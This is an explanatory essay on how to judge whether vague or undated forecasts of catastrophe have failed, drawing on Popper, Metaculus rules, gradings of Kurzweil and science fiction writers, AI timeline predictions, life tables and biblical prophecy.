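# When a vague or open-ended forecast of catastrophe counts as failed

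## What a forecast must say before it can fail

A forecast of catastrophe predicts a very large disaster, such as a famine, a pandemic, a nuclear war or human extinction. Some forecasters name a year, but many give a loose period, no period, or only a probability. When time passes without the disaster, people disagree about whether the forecast was wrong. Scoring a forecast means judging what the forecaster said against what happened. Whether the danger was real is a separate question, because a forecaster can have good reasons to worry and still be wrong.

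Suppose that in January 2016 four people publish claims about the same imaginary crop disease:

- "A blight will destroy most of the world's wheat harvest by the end of 2025."
- "A blight will destroy most of the world's wheat harvest within our lifetimes."
- "A blight will destroy most of the world's wheat harvest some day."
- "There is a 10% chance that a blight will destroy most of the world's wheat harvest by the end of 2025."

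Ten ordinary harvests follow. The flat claim about 2025 is now clearly wrong. The "lifetimes" claim is still open, because only ten years have passed of a span that might run to eighty or more, depending on whose lifetimes the author meant. Logically, the "some day" claim is no closer to being refuted than it was in 2016. The person who said 10% gave a 90% chance to the kind of decade that occurred, which is mildly to their credit. But one decade is very little evidence, since the same harvests would also be consistent with a forecast of 1% or 30%.

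### The parts of a testable forecast

Seismologists have had to be strict about wording because the public hears many earthquake predictions. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) requires a prediction to define the date and time, the location and the magnitude. If an earthquake loosely resembles the prediction but is far off on one of these, USGS counts the prediction as failed, whatever its author claims. USGS says that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, but that its scientists can calculate probabilities for an area over a number of years. Lumen Learning's *Earthquake Prediction* reproduces one such forecast for the San Francisco area, a 62% probability of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater between 2003 and 2032.

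The San Francisco forecast has three of the four parts that a scorer looks for. It names an event, with a place and a threshold, so that people can agree on whether it happened. It sets a deadline, the last moment at which the event could happen and still make the forecast true. It also gives a probability. A forecaster who leaves the probability out and just says that the event will happen has made a categorical claim. The fourth part is a condition, which this forecast does not need. Many warnings do have one, in the form "if A happens, B will follow" or "B will happen unless we do A", which makes them conditional forecasts.

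A forecast can specify a time, place and magnitude and still be worthless. The USGS's examples of bad predictions include a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States within 30 days. Some earthquake will always fit that description, so the forecast has no realistic way to fail, and its author deserves no credit when it comes true.

The same parts appear in question form on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. A typical question there reads "Will X happen by date Y?" and comes with resolution criteria, which are written rules, fixed in advance, for what observation would settle the question and how. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend checking whether a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the event happened, a test they credit to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. "Will the US decline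 as a world power?" does poorly on this test because even a clairvoyant would have to ask what "decline" meant. Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, moderators also look for absolute dates such as "September 26, 2021" and don't accept "in this century".

### The five verdicts

A scorer who has a claim in front of them, and knows what has happened so far, can give it one of five statuses.

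| Status | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Came true | The event happened by the deadline. | "A blight by the end of 2025"; the blight strikes in 2021. |
| Failed | The deadline passed without the event. | "A blight by the end of 2025"; every harvest to 2025 is normal. |
| Pending | The deadline lies ahead and the event has not happened. | "A blight by the end of 2060", scored in 2026. |
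| Void | The claim depended on a condition that did not come about, so nothing ever tested it. | "If farmers give up crop rotation, a blight by the end of 2025"; farmers keep rotating. |
| Unscorable | The wording is too vague for any observation to settle the claim. | "By 2025 humanity will have lost its bond with the soil." |

People most often forget the status "void". Metaculus illustrates it with a forecaster who gives two probabilities of rain tomorrow, one in case it rains today and one in case it stays dry. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the forecast for the dry case and scores only the other one. Disaster warnings are often conditional too ("unless governments act"), and if governments did act, the warning is void. Its author is not marked wrong, but gets no credit for a correct forecast either, even if they are sure the warning prevented the disaster.

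Even with a deadline, a forecast cannot be scored if nobody can say what event it predicts. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question for that reason. It also has a result called Ambiguous for cases where the question was clear but the facts are not, for example because news reports conflict. Forecasts of catastrophe should seldom need that result, because people would notice an event as large as a blight destroying most of the world's wheat.

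Two of the four claims from 2016 do not fit the table well. The deadline for the 10% claim passed without a blight, but it would be wrong to say the forecast failed, because the forecaster thought a blight unlikely. Probability forecasts should be scored instead of marked as failed or not, for example with the Brier score (the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome). A score means little until the forecaster has made many forecasts.

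The "some day" claim has the opposite problem. It has no deadline, so it stays pending until the blight arrives and can never fail. Metaculus warns question writers against this pattern because a question with no clear mechanism for resolving No can realistically only resolve Yes or be annulled, which biases the question and gives forecasters bad incentives.

### Why "some day" cannot be refuted

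Popper (1959) argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that a statement belongs to empirical science only if experience can refute it. Statements that merely assert that something exists, such as "there are white ravens", fail this test. One white raven would prove the statement true, but no number of black ravens can prove it false, because nobody can search all of space and time for a white one. The reverse holds for "all ravens are black", which one white raven would refute but no search could finish proving. Popper called both kinds of statement unilaterally decidable, meaning that observation can settle each of them in only one direction.

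Popper was writing about ravens and not about prophecies, but the form carries over. "A blight will strike some day" asserts that there is at least one moment after January 2016 at which a blight strikes. To refute it, an observer would have to check every later moment, and there is always another one to come. (Strictly, the claim is tamer than Popper's ravens, since it concerns one planet and one crop. What it shares with them is the open end in time, and short of the world giving up wheat altogether, that is enough.)

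If the forecast adds "by the end of 2025", the observer has ten years to check and finishes on the last day of 2025. Popper described the same step in reverse. If we start from "there is a raven in region k", where k is a bounded stretch of space and time, and drop the mention of k, we are left with a bare existence claim that nobody can refute. His example of an ordinary refutable statement is "It will rain here tomorrow", which is a forecast with a place and a deadline.

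An undated forecast can still be true and meaningful. A blight may well strike in 2090, in which case the "some day" claim was true all along. Popper complained in a later note that critics kept attributing to him the view that irrefutable statements have no meaning, which he called a myth. Of the test of refutability he wrote: "It draws a line inside meaningful language, not around it." He also allowed that an existence claim can become testable when combined with other statements. Chemists looked in vain for the element with atomic number 72, now called hafnium, until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced from his theory several of the properties it should have. A "some day" forecaster could similarly make the claim testable by explaining how the blight would develop and what farmers should expect to see within five years.

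Of course, irrefutability is no recommendation either. "Some day the sea will turn to lemonade" is just as safe from refutation.

Forecasters can keep defending a prediction that has no date, even when the predicted event hasn't happened. In November 2010, 23 academics, economists and money managers wrote to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, to object to the central bank's plan to buy bonds on a large scale. *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*, published by the Manhattan Institute, said that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation". Four years later inflation was still low. Bloomberg reporters interviewed nine of the signatories for *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014), and everyone who commented stood by the letter. The historian Niall Ferguson pointed to the word "risk" and added, "note the absence of a date". Douglas Holtz-Eakin,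 a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said, "The clever thing forecasters do is never give a number and a date."

Ferguson was right that four years of low inflation cannot contradict a warning of an undated risk. But on that reading, forty years could not have contradicted it either, and it is hard to see what Bernanke was supposed to learn from it. Popper remarked that a law of nature is more informative the more it prohibits, and the same applies to a forecast.

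### Failure by degrees

Refutation is all or nothing, but evidence usually comes in degrees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none anywhere. In *Absence of Evidence*, the data scientist Allen Downey uses the same example to show that not finding something can still be evidence. People have explored most of the world's land, so he estimates a 99% chance that somebody would have found a unicorn if any existed. The lack of a discovery therefore has a 1% probability if unicorns exist and is certain if they do not, so it favours "no unicorns" by 100 to 1.

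This figure is a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. It measures how far the observation should shift belief. The philosopher Elliott Sober notes that there are other ways to measure the strength of evidence, but this one is simple and suits forecasts because a forecast is already a statement about how likely things are.

On an alarmed view of the wheat blight, the coming year has a 50% chance of passing without a blight. On a calm view, the chance is 99%. If no blight comes, the evidence favours the calm view by 0.99 to 0.50, or about 2 to 1. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the calm one about 66%, and someone who began 90% sure of the alarmed view should drop to about 82%. The quiet year is evidence against the alarmed view, but far from enough to refute it.

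The same arithmetic applies to the claims from 2016, if each is compared with a rival forecast that gave a quiet decade a 99% probability. The categorical claim about 2025 gave a quiet decade zero probability, so that outcome favors the rival by more than any finite ratio, which is what it means for a claim to be refuted. The 10% claim gave a quiet decade a 90% probability, so the same outcome favors the rival by only 1.1 to 1 and is very weak evidence against the claim.

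Suppose a fifth person had forecast a 90% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2025. This forecaster didn't strictly rule out a quiet decade, since they gave it a 10% chance, but the ratio against them is about 10 to 1. A scorer who recorded only "did not fail" would discard most of the evidence from the decade.

A ratio cannot yet be calculated for the "lifetimes" and "some day" claims, because neither author said how likely a quiet first decade was. Someone must first supply a hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next year given that it has not happened so far. Ten good harvests are considerable evidence against the blight forecast if the author's reasons implied that the blight was close, but very weak evidence if it could as easily come in five hundred years as in five.

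### Why the verdict matters

People use the record of past forecasts as evidence about new ones. *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay about the habit of dismissing people who worry about AI as "doomsday prophets", gives the usual argument that new predictions of human extinction are dubious because past ones have never been correct. The essay accepts this as a legitimate but weak induction from a historical trend. (For extinction in particular, the record could hardly look different, since a correct prediction would leave nobody to record it.) Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that the number of technological apocalypses people have expected suggests a common social pattern, although each prediction still needs to be judged on its own reasoning.

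Both arguments rely on a count, which needs a rule for what to include. The rule matters even for the four claims from 2016. No blight had struck by the end of 2025, so a critic could say that all four forecasters were wrong, but a scorer who used the statuses above would find only one failure.

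## Recording the claim: the event, the wording and the conditions

People who argue about whether a forecast failed often turn out to disagree about what the forecaster said. A scorer can avoid much of this by writing the claim down carefully before checking whether it came true. The steps, in order, are:

1. Find the original statement, in the book, article or speech where the forecaster made it. A later summary will not do.
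2. Copy the exact words and the date, including any "may" or "probably", with enough of the surrounding text to show what the words meant.
3. Fix the event threshold, which is the smallest event that would make the claim true.
4. List the conditions that the forecaster attached, or note that there were none.
5. Have a second person do steps 3 and 4 separately, before either of you looks at what happened, and compare the results.

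The opening of *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, is useful for practising how to record a claim, because it contains two claims that are easy to mistake for one. Dan Luu reprints the passage in *Futurist predictions* (2022), a long review of well-known futurists' track records.

| Part of the record | The famine claim | The population claim |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" | Food programs give only "a stay of execution" without population control |
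| Event threshold | At least 200 million deaths from starvation | None given |
| Deadline | End of 1979 ("in the 1970s") | None given |
| Hedge | None | None |
| Condition | None ("in spite of any crash programs") | Applies only if population control is missing or fails |

The first threshold, "hundreds of millions" of deaths, ought to mean at least 200 million, but a lenient coder might accept 100 million. Famines in the 1970s killed far fewer people than either figure, so the famine claim failed at the end of 1979 on either reading.

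The entry for the condition matters more. Ehrlich wrote that people would starve whatever crash programs anyone began, so a defender can't excuse the forecast by saying that the large rise in farm yields after 1968 averted the famine. A scorer who worked from a summary such as "Ehrlich warned of famine unless the world acted" would have marked the claim void.

### The clairvoyance test

The imaginary clairvoyant that Metaculus recommends to question writers comes from decision analysis, which helps people make decisions under uncertainty. Analysts want a probability for each event that affects the decision, but a probability means little if the people estimating it have different events in mind. The clairvoyant can see every future death certificate and bank balance but does not interpret language, and so cannot fill in what the wording leaves out.

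"Civilisation will collapse" fails at once. The clairvoyant would have to ask which civilisation, what counts as collapse, and by when. A first repair might be:

- "World population will fall drastically by 2050."

This names something countable, but the clairvoyant would still ask how far "drastically" is, and whether a slow decline from low birth rates counts. Most people who predict collapse have something sudden in mind, so the claim needs a size and a speed:

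- "At some moment from 2027 to 2050, at least 25% fewer people will be alive than five years before."

The clairvoyant can now say yes or no. The scorer, who is not clairvoyant, also needs a source for the numbers, such as the United Nations' population estimates. (This is awkward for collapse in particular, since the UN's statisticians might be among the casualties. It is worth naming a fallback.)

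But the rewritten claim may not be the one the forecaster made. The forecaster may have expected states and long-distance trade to disappear while most people survived on farms. Population would then be the wrong measure, and a halving of world economic output within five years might be a better one. If the original text doesn't settle which was meant, the scorer can try both thresholds. The vagueness doesn't matter if the result is the same under both, but if the results differ and neither reading is clearly better, the original claim was unscorable.

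Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, recommend this kind of rewriting for predictions about AI. One of their examples is a forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040. To score it, someone has to read the original paper closely to learn what would count as an Omega point and, more importantly, what would not. They also warn against a trick Schopenhauer described, which is to stretch an opponent's claim and narrow your own. Scorers can do this to a catastrophe forecast by setting the threshold at Armageddon if they are hostile to it, or at a bad recession if they are friendly.

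No written threshold covers every odd case. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on principles for resolving forecasts, compares the problem with accounting. A company might end its financial year on December 18 to leave out a big loss on December 23. Rules-based accounting forbids this only if a specific rule prohibits it, whereas principles-based accounting forbids it because it plainly defeats the purpose of accounts. A scorer can combine the two approaches by writing down a threshold and adding a sentence on what the forecaster was warning about.

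### Conditions

Armstrong and Sotala cite the economist Robin Hanson's conditional forecast that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. The forecast applies only if someone builds such an AI, and a scorer should record that condition from the start.

A forecast that contains "unless" can be harder to judge. Suppose somebody wrote in January 2016, "Unless farmers replace today's wheat with resistant seed by the end of 2020, a blight will destroy most of the world's harvest by the end of 2025." If, as before, no blight came, the verdict depends on whether farmers replaced their wheat by the end of 2020.

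- **Farmers acted.** By 2020 they have replaced the old wheat everywhere. The claim is void. Perhaps the new seed prevented a blight and perhaps none was coming, but the harvests cannot tell us which.
- **Farmers did nothing.** They go on sowing the old wheat, and ten normal harvests follow. The claim failed.
- **Farmers half acted.** They switch on 45% of the world's wheat land. The forecaster says that the world took the warning seriously, while a critic says that most of the crop was still exposed. The verdict is disputed.

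Scorers mark a claim "disputed" when they cannot choose between void and failed because the record does not say how much action would have been enough. It is not a sixth status. Giving the action a threshold too, such as resistant seed on 80% of wheat land, resolves the dispute. Under that wording the claim failed, because farmers switched on only 45%. If the original claim offers no basis for a figure, it is more honest to list it as disputed than to invent one.

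If farmers had switched everywhere and the blight had struck anyway, the claim would strictly still be void, since it covered only a world without the new seed. But many readers would have taken "unless" as a promise that the seed would keep them safe. If the forecaster made that promise in the surrounding text, it belongs in the record as a second claim, which would have failed.

The record should include only conditions that the forecaster stated. Armstrong and Sotala allow an analyst to supply hidden assumptions that the predictor never consciously made. This is a good way to find out where two experts really disagree, but it is dangerous for scoring. As Armstrong and Sotala observe, each caveat shrinks the set of worlds in which the prediction applies, so the prediction becomes more likely to be true and constrains our expectations less. With enough caveats, a scorer could save any forecast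 from being counted as failed. If a decade passes without the disaster and the forecaster only then says that the warning prevented it, that is also a new condition, and it comes too late to be recorded.

### Coding before looking

In blind double coding, two people classify the same material separately, without information that might sway them. This is easy for a forecast about 2060 because the outcome is unknown. With an old forecast of collapse, both coders already know that civilisation survived. They can still work from the text alone, write down the threshold a reader at the time would have understood, and have somebody else check it against events.

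Hiding the forecaster's name also helps. Armstrong and Sotala suggest this for judging non-experts' predictions. When the name can't be hidden, they suggest checking that the prediction would seem just as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber.

People who score old forecasts have seldom managed to record all this. The best-documented attempts cover technology forecasts, few of which are about catastrophes, but the difficulties with wording are the same.

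### Five gradings of Ray Kurzweil

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made forecasts for 2009, 2019 and later years. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 forecasts for 2009 and judged 115 of them "entirely correct". He called another 12 "essentially correct" because he thought they were only a few years off and he had dated the book's forecasts by decade. Together, these two groups made up 86% of the forecasts. He rated 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong.

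Many of these verdicts depend on thresholds that Kurzweil explained only after 2009. He counted the forecast that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" as true because people carried devices in their shirt pockets and wore iPods as pins. He also counted as true the forecast that "most portable computers" would lack keyboards, by including music players and cameras. His reading of the second forecast has some support, because the full passage describes devices that make phone calls and give directions, and critics had quoted only the short version. But a reader in 1999 could not have known that a computer in a pocket would count as embedded in clothing. Choosing the threshold after seeing the outcome is tempting because each choice can be defended on its own.

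In *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, Armstrong (2013) gave volunteers Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009, with written instructions for judging them. The volunteers rated each statement separately, in random order, from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Armstrong told them to allow two extra years and to read words like "routinely" as someone in 1999 would have imagined them. Under his rule for vague claims, "No gain from ambiguity", a prophecy that two mighty towers will fall gets no credit for the September 11 attacks, because nobody could have foreseen the attacks from its wording.

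Nine of the eighteen volunteers submitted a total of 531 ratings of 172 statements. In the companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, Armstrong reported that 42% of these ratings were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave harsher ratings, at 30% and 57% respectively. The Youtopia volunteers chose which statements to rate, and anyone who disagreed with a rating could enter a second opinion in the next column, so the rating was not blind. In both groups, a little over 10% of the ratings were "cannot decide".

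The graders disagreed on how many forecasts there were. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier self-assessment in which Kurzweil counted 108 forecasts from the book. He later counted 147, and Armstrong counted 172. Splitting a forecast can affect the score because one part can be easier to get right than another. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting conventional roads.

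Armstrong later repeated the exercise for the 2019 forecasts, with 34 volunteers, 105 statements and 3,078 ratings. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, summarises the outcome as 52% flatly false, with the two false categories outnumbering the two true ones by almost 3 to 1. The volunteers agreed only moderately. The standard deviation of the ratings for a single statement averaged 0.97, on a scale where full agreement gives 0 and an even split between "true" and "false" gives 2. They were unanimous on five statements, all of which they called false.

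About 12% of those ratings were "true", but Luu objects to treating this as the share of forecasts that came true. Averaging the ratings for each statement first leaves only 3 of the 105 statements that round to "true". That is a fair correction, but averaging also moves every disputed statement towards the middle. Only 32 statements average 4.5 or worse, so the false share drops too, from 52% to about 30%. Luu's complaint that raters skipped statements is stronger for 2009, when the volunteers rated anything from 10 statements to all 172, than for 2019, when 24 of the 34 rated every statement.

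Luu also graded Kurzweil's forecasts strictly as written and found 4 of 59 right. The list came from Wikipedia's bullet-point summary of Kurzweil's predictions, which an associate of Kurzweil's had cited in support of the 86% figure. That made the summary reasonable to grade, but reading it strictly is odd because some of the wording may be a Wikipedia editor's. Working from a summary is the same mistake as quoting a headline, because the scorer can end up grading someone else's words instead of the forecaster's.

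| Grading | Material | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 forecasts for 2009 | 86% | 2%, and 12% partly right |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% of ratings | 46% of ratings |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same list, less one statement | 30% of ratings | 57% of ratings |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | About a quarter of ratings | About two-thirds of ratings |
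| Luu | 59 forecasts from Wikipedia, various years | 7% | 93% |

Only the first three rows concern the same forecasts, and they still run from 86% down to 30%. Generosity about dates explains little of that gap, because Armstrong gave Kurzweil two years' grace. Most of it probably comes from what the graders took the words to mean. (Kurzweil might add that some volunteers did not know what technology already existed in 2009.)

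### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky also had the research firm Arb score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted people who had thought hard about the future but were not famous for being right about it. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and scored each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous/near miss. It rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the author's dated predictions.

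| Forecaster | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the percentages that leave out the ambiguous cases. Luu replies that a near miss is still a miss. Luu is right about near misses, but the ambiguous cases also include claims that nobody could settle, and those should not count against the forecaster.

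Luu also objects to how Arb handled hedges. Arb scored a prediction that something "may well" happen as unambiguously right, along with a passage from Asimov that consists mostly of questions about computers in sport. Luu would have left both out. Ignoring a hedge gives the forecaster full credit for a claim that could hardly have been wrong. It can also be unfair to the forecaster. The 2010 letter to Ben Bernanke, for example, warned of a "risk" of inflation, so treating it as a flat prediction would misrepresent it.

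The record should include the text around a forecast, because it can change what the forecast means. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years. On its own, the sentence looks correct, since Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. Arb marked it wrong because it belongs to a scene about an elderly aunt who has retired to the Moon, so Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people.

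Arb paid $5 for each correction to its spreadsheet, which caught some errors but does not measure how closely two scorers would agree. As a small check, Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had OpenAI's o1 language model repeat the work on one newspaper article by Asimov. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had found and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb.

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Two scorers choosing at random among three scores, each equally likely, would agree a third of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.70 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Even this overstates the agreement, because Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's,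 and ten predictions is a very small sample.

### Extracting dates from AI predictions

Armstrong and Sotala started from a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, of which 95 said when human-level AI would arrive. To compare those 95, Armstrong, working alone, reduced each to a single year. If a predictor gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint, rounded down. If a predictor named the year by which AI was 50% likely, he used that year. For a group of experts, he used the median expert's date.

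The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, and the time between prediction and predicted date had much the same spread for these as for the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of doing better than non-experts.

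Their rules are better suited to that comparison than to judging whether a forecast failed. A prediction of AI between 2010 and 2030 is entered as 2020, but it has not failed until the end of 2030. Armstrong also substituted one event for another. If a predictor gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), he entered it as the date for human-level AI. The paper justifies this by saying that such cases were few and about equally common in each direction. That may be good enough for an average, but it could produce a wrong verdict on any one of those predictors.

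Armstrong and Sotala put the data online and invited readers to make their own estimates, which was sensible because some entries were judgement calls. Armstrong had to decide, for instance, whether "within thirty years" was a range or an end date. Under his midpoint rule, a forecast made in 1980 would be recorded as 1995 if the phrase is a range and as 2010 if it is an end date.

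## Turning "soon" or "within our lifetimes" into a deadline

"Within thirty years" is ambiguous, but it contains a number. Many warnings of catastrophe have only a phrase such as "soon" or "within our lifetimes", which a scorer has to turn into a calendar date. This is worth trying because even a loose phrase rules something out, unlike a claim with no time word. If somebody said in 1970 that disaster was coming soon, and it had not come by 2026, the forecast has failed under any ordinary meaning of "soon", but it is hard to decide when it failed.

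### Four ways to find a date

Suppose a 40-year-old speaker tells a public meeting in January 1970, "Civilisation will collapse within our lifetimes." The scorer has already decided what counts as a collapse, and none has happened.

The speaker knows best what they meant by "soon", so asking them at the time of the forecast would settle the deadline. Asking decades later gives much weaker evidence. Someone who made a forecast in 1970 and is asked about it in 2020 knows that any deadline before 2020 makes them wrong, which can distort even an honest person's memory. An answer against their own interest, such as "I was thinking of about 2000", is still good evidence. Many forecasters whose claims are old enough to score have died and can't be asked.

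A scorer can avoid this problem by using other statements the speaker made at the time, since the outcome could not have influenced them. For example, the same speech might have urged the audience to prepare for the 1980s, or an interview that spring might have mentioned the end of the century. Paul Ehrlich's famine claim needed no guesswork because he wrote "in the 1970s" in the same passage. But a speaker who gave twenty talks may have named several dates, some for a milder disaster, and a hostile scorer can pick the earliest. Among the statements that clearly concern the same event, the scorer should prefer the one made closest in time to the forecast.

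If the record has no more detail, the scorer can use the latest natural reading, which is the latest date an ordinary listener would have thought the words covered. This avoids marking a forecast as failed while it could still fairly come true. But a later deadline also makes a forecast more likely to come true by chance. If collapse had a steady 1% chance each year, a claim made in January 1970 would have about a 30% chance of coming true by the end of 2005 and a 70% chance by the end of 2090. A scorer who allows the later date should therefore give less credit for a hit.

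The last option is to set an early, a middle and a late deadline and check whether the verdict changes. Often it doesn't, and there is no need to keep arguing about the wording. When it does, readers can see how much the verdict depends on how the wording is read. But they don't get a single verdict, so anyone counting failures across many forecasts still has to choose one of the three deadlines.

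### The 1970 claim and a life table

The three deadlines for "within our lifetimes" can come from official statistics. *Life Tables for the United States Social Security Area 1900-2100* (Bell and Miller, 2005) gives the average number of years that Americans of each age have left to live, in two kinds of table. A period table applies the death rates of one short period, such as 1970, to a whole life. A cohort table follows the people born in one year, using recorded death rates for the past and projected ones for the future.

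The choice between period and cohort life tables changes the deadline slightly here. A man aged 40 in 1970 could expect to live another 31.6 years according to that year's period table, but 35.4 years according to the cohort table for men born in 1930, because death rates fell after 1970. The cohort table is the better choice, since the question is when these particular people would die. However, a scorer in 1970 could not have known the later death rates, and would have set the man's deadline at 2001 instead of 2005 using the period table.

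The choice of whose lifetime to use matters far more. The early deadline is the speaker's expected death, and the middle one is the expected death of a 20-year-old in the audience. The late deadline is the death of the last person who was alive in January 1970. Bell and Miller's tables stop at age 119, and a baby born that month would turn 120 in 2090. The table below rounds each deadline to the end of the year and assumes no collapse happens.

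| Whose lifetime | Average years left in 1970 | Deadline | Scored in 2000 | Scored in 2008 | Scored in 2020 | Scored in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker, if a man | 35.4 | End of 2005 | Pending | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| The speaker, if a woman | 40.4 | End of 2010 | Pending | Pending | Failed | Failed |
| A 20-year-old man | 56.1 | End of 2026 | Pending | Pending | Pending | Failed |
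| A 20-year-old woman | 61.4 | End of 2031 | Pending | Pending | Pending | Pending |
| The last person then alive | Up to 120 | End of 2090 | Pending | Pending | Pending | Pending |

Everybody can agree that the claim is pending until the end of 2005 and has failed once 2090 is over. In the 85 years in between, whether it has failed depends on how it is read, and a critic and a defender can each choose the reading that suits them.

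A scorer who uses the early deadline, the speaker's expected date of death, will declare the claim failed when the speaker is more likely than not still alive and could reasonably object. The expected date is an average, and people who die fairly young pull it down. On Bell and Miller's figures, about 56% of the men and 58% of the women who were 40 in 1970 would outlive their expected date. Roughly one in ten of the women would still be alive in 2025, at 95.

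Using the speaker's actual death as the deadline doesn't fix this. If the speaker had died in 1971, the claim would have failed within two years, and plainly nobody at the meeting understood it that way. A scorer should be able to work out the deadline on the day of the speech.

When someone addressing a meeting says "our lifetimes", "our" includes the audience, and this audience included people of 20. "Our" probably did not include newborn babies, let alone the one baby in the world who would live longest. A speaker who wanted to cover babies would more naturally have said "within our children's lifetimes". According to the tables, a girl born in 1970 could expect to live almost 81 years, which would put the deadline for that phrase at about the end of 2050.

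### "This generation shall not pass"

Christians have argued for centuries over a forecast with this kind of date. In Mark 13, Jesus describes the cataclysmic end of the age and the coming of the Son of Man, and promises that "this generation will not pass away until all these things take place" (verse 30, as quoted by the C.S. Lewis Institute).

The plainest reading of "this generation" is the people then living. Jesus spoke in about AD 30, so an early deadline of forty years falls in about AD 70. A late deadline, the death of the last person alive when he spoke, falls somewhere in the second century. If "all these things" includes the end of the age, the forecast failed by both deadlines, so the looseness of "generation" doesn't change the result. Many scholars have read the verse this way. Patheos' *Do Evangelicals Know that C. S. Lewis Said Jesus "Was Wrong"* credits the German scholar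 H. S. Reimarus (1694–1768) with first making the view well known.

Others keep the deadline but reinterpret the event. The Victorian preacher Charles Spurgeon, whom a contributor quotes in the forum thread *Is this the most embarrassing verse in the Bible*, held that the Roman siege of Jerusalem in AD 70 fulfilled the prophecy, at "just about the ordinary limit of a generation". On this reading, the forecast came true on time. A scorer could still question whether the fall of one city can be the event in a passage that also describes the sun going dark and the stars falling from heaven, but that is a question about the event threshold.

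Two further readings change the word "generation" itself:

- It means the generation that will be alive when the signs begin. The forecast then has a length but no starting point. It stays pending until somebody can show that the signs have started, after which it would have a real deadline.
- It means a people, such as the Jews, or a kind of person, such as the faithful or the wicked. The deadline disappears, because a people can last indefinitely.

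The second letter of Peter replies to delay more generally. It predicts that scoffers will ask what has become of the promised coming, and answers in 3:8 that to God one day is like a thousand years. This doesn't give a rate for converting God's time into ours. The first comparison would stretch a forty-year generation to more than 14 million years, but the verse then adds that a thousand years are like one day. That may be the point theologically, but for a scorer it removes the deadline from every time word in the prophecy, including any that seemed clear.

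C. S. Lewis, a defender of Christianity, used none of these arguments. He kept the ordinary meaning of "generation" and tried to explain why the prediction failed. The Christian Post's *Is this the most embarrassing verse in the Bible* recounts that his essay "The World's Last Night" has an unbeliever make the case against Jesus, including the sentence "And he was wrong." Lewis then calls the verse, in his own voice, "certainly the most embarrassing verse in the Bible". The title of the Patheos article attributes "was wrong" to Lewis himself, which isn't quite fair, though he conceded nearly as much. He pointed out that two verses later Jesus says that nobody knows the day or the hour, not even the Son, and concluded that Jesus really was ignorant of the date.

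That later verse does not loosen the deadline. Someone can be sure that a parcel will arrive this week without knowing which day, and they are still wrong if it hasn't come by Sunday night.

Another saying of Jesus gives some support for reading "this generation" as the lifetime of his hearers. In Mark 9:1, he tells them that some of those standing there will not taste death before they see the kingdom of God come with power. Interpreters also disagree about what event he meant here, but the time limit is clearly the lifetime of people in the crowd.

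### How long is "soon"?

A life table doesn't help with "soon" or "imminent", but research on how listeners understand such words might. *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials* (Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder, 1985) reports two experiments in which people read sentences with words like "soon" and "just" and estimated the interval in numbers. Their estimates were generally longer for acts that are rare or take a long time. For example, John can have "just married" much longer ago than he can have "just smoked a cigarette".

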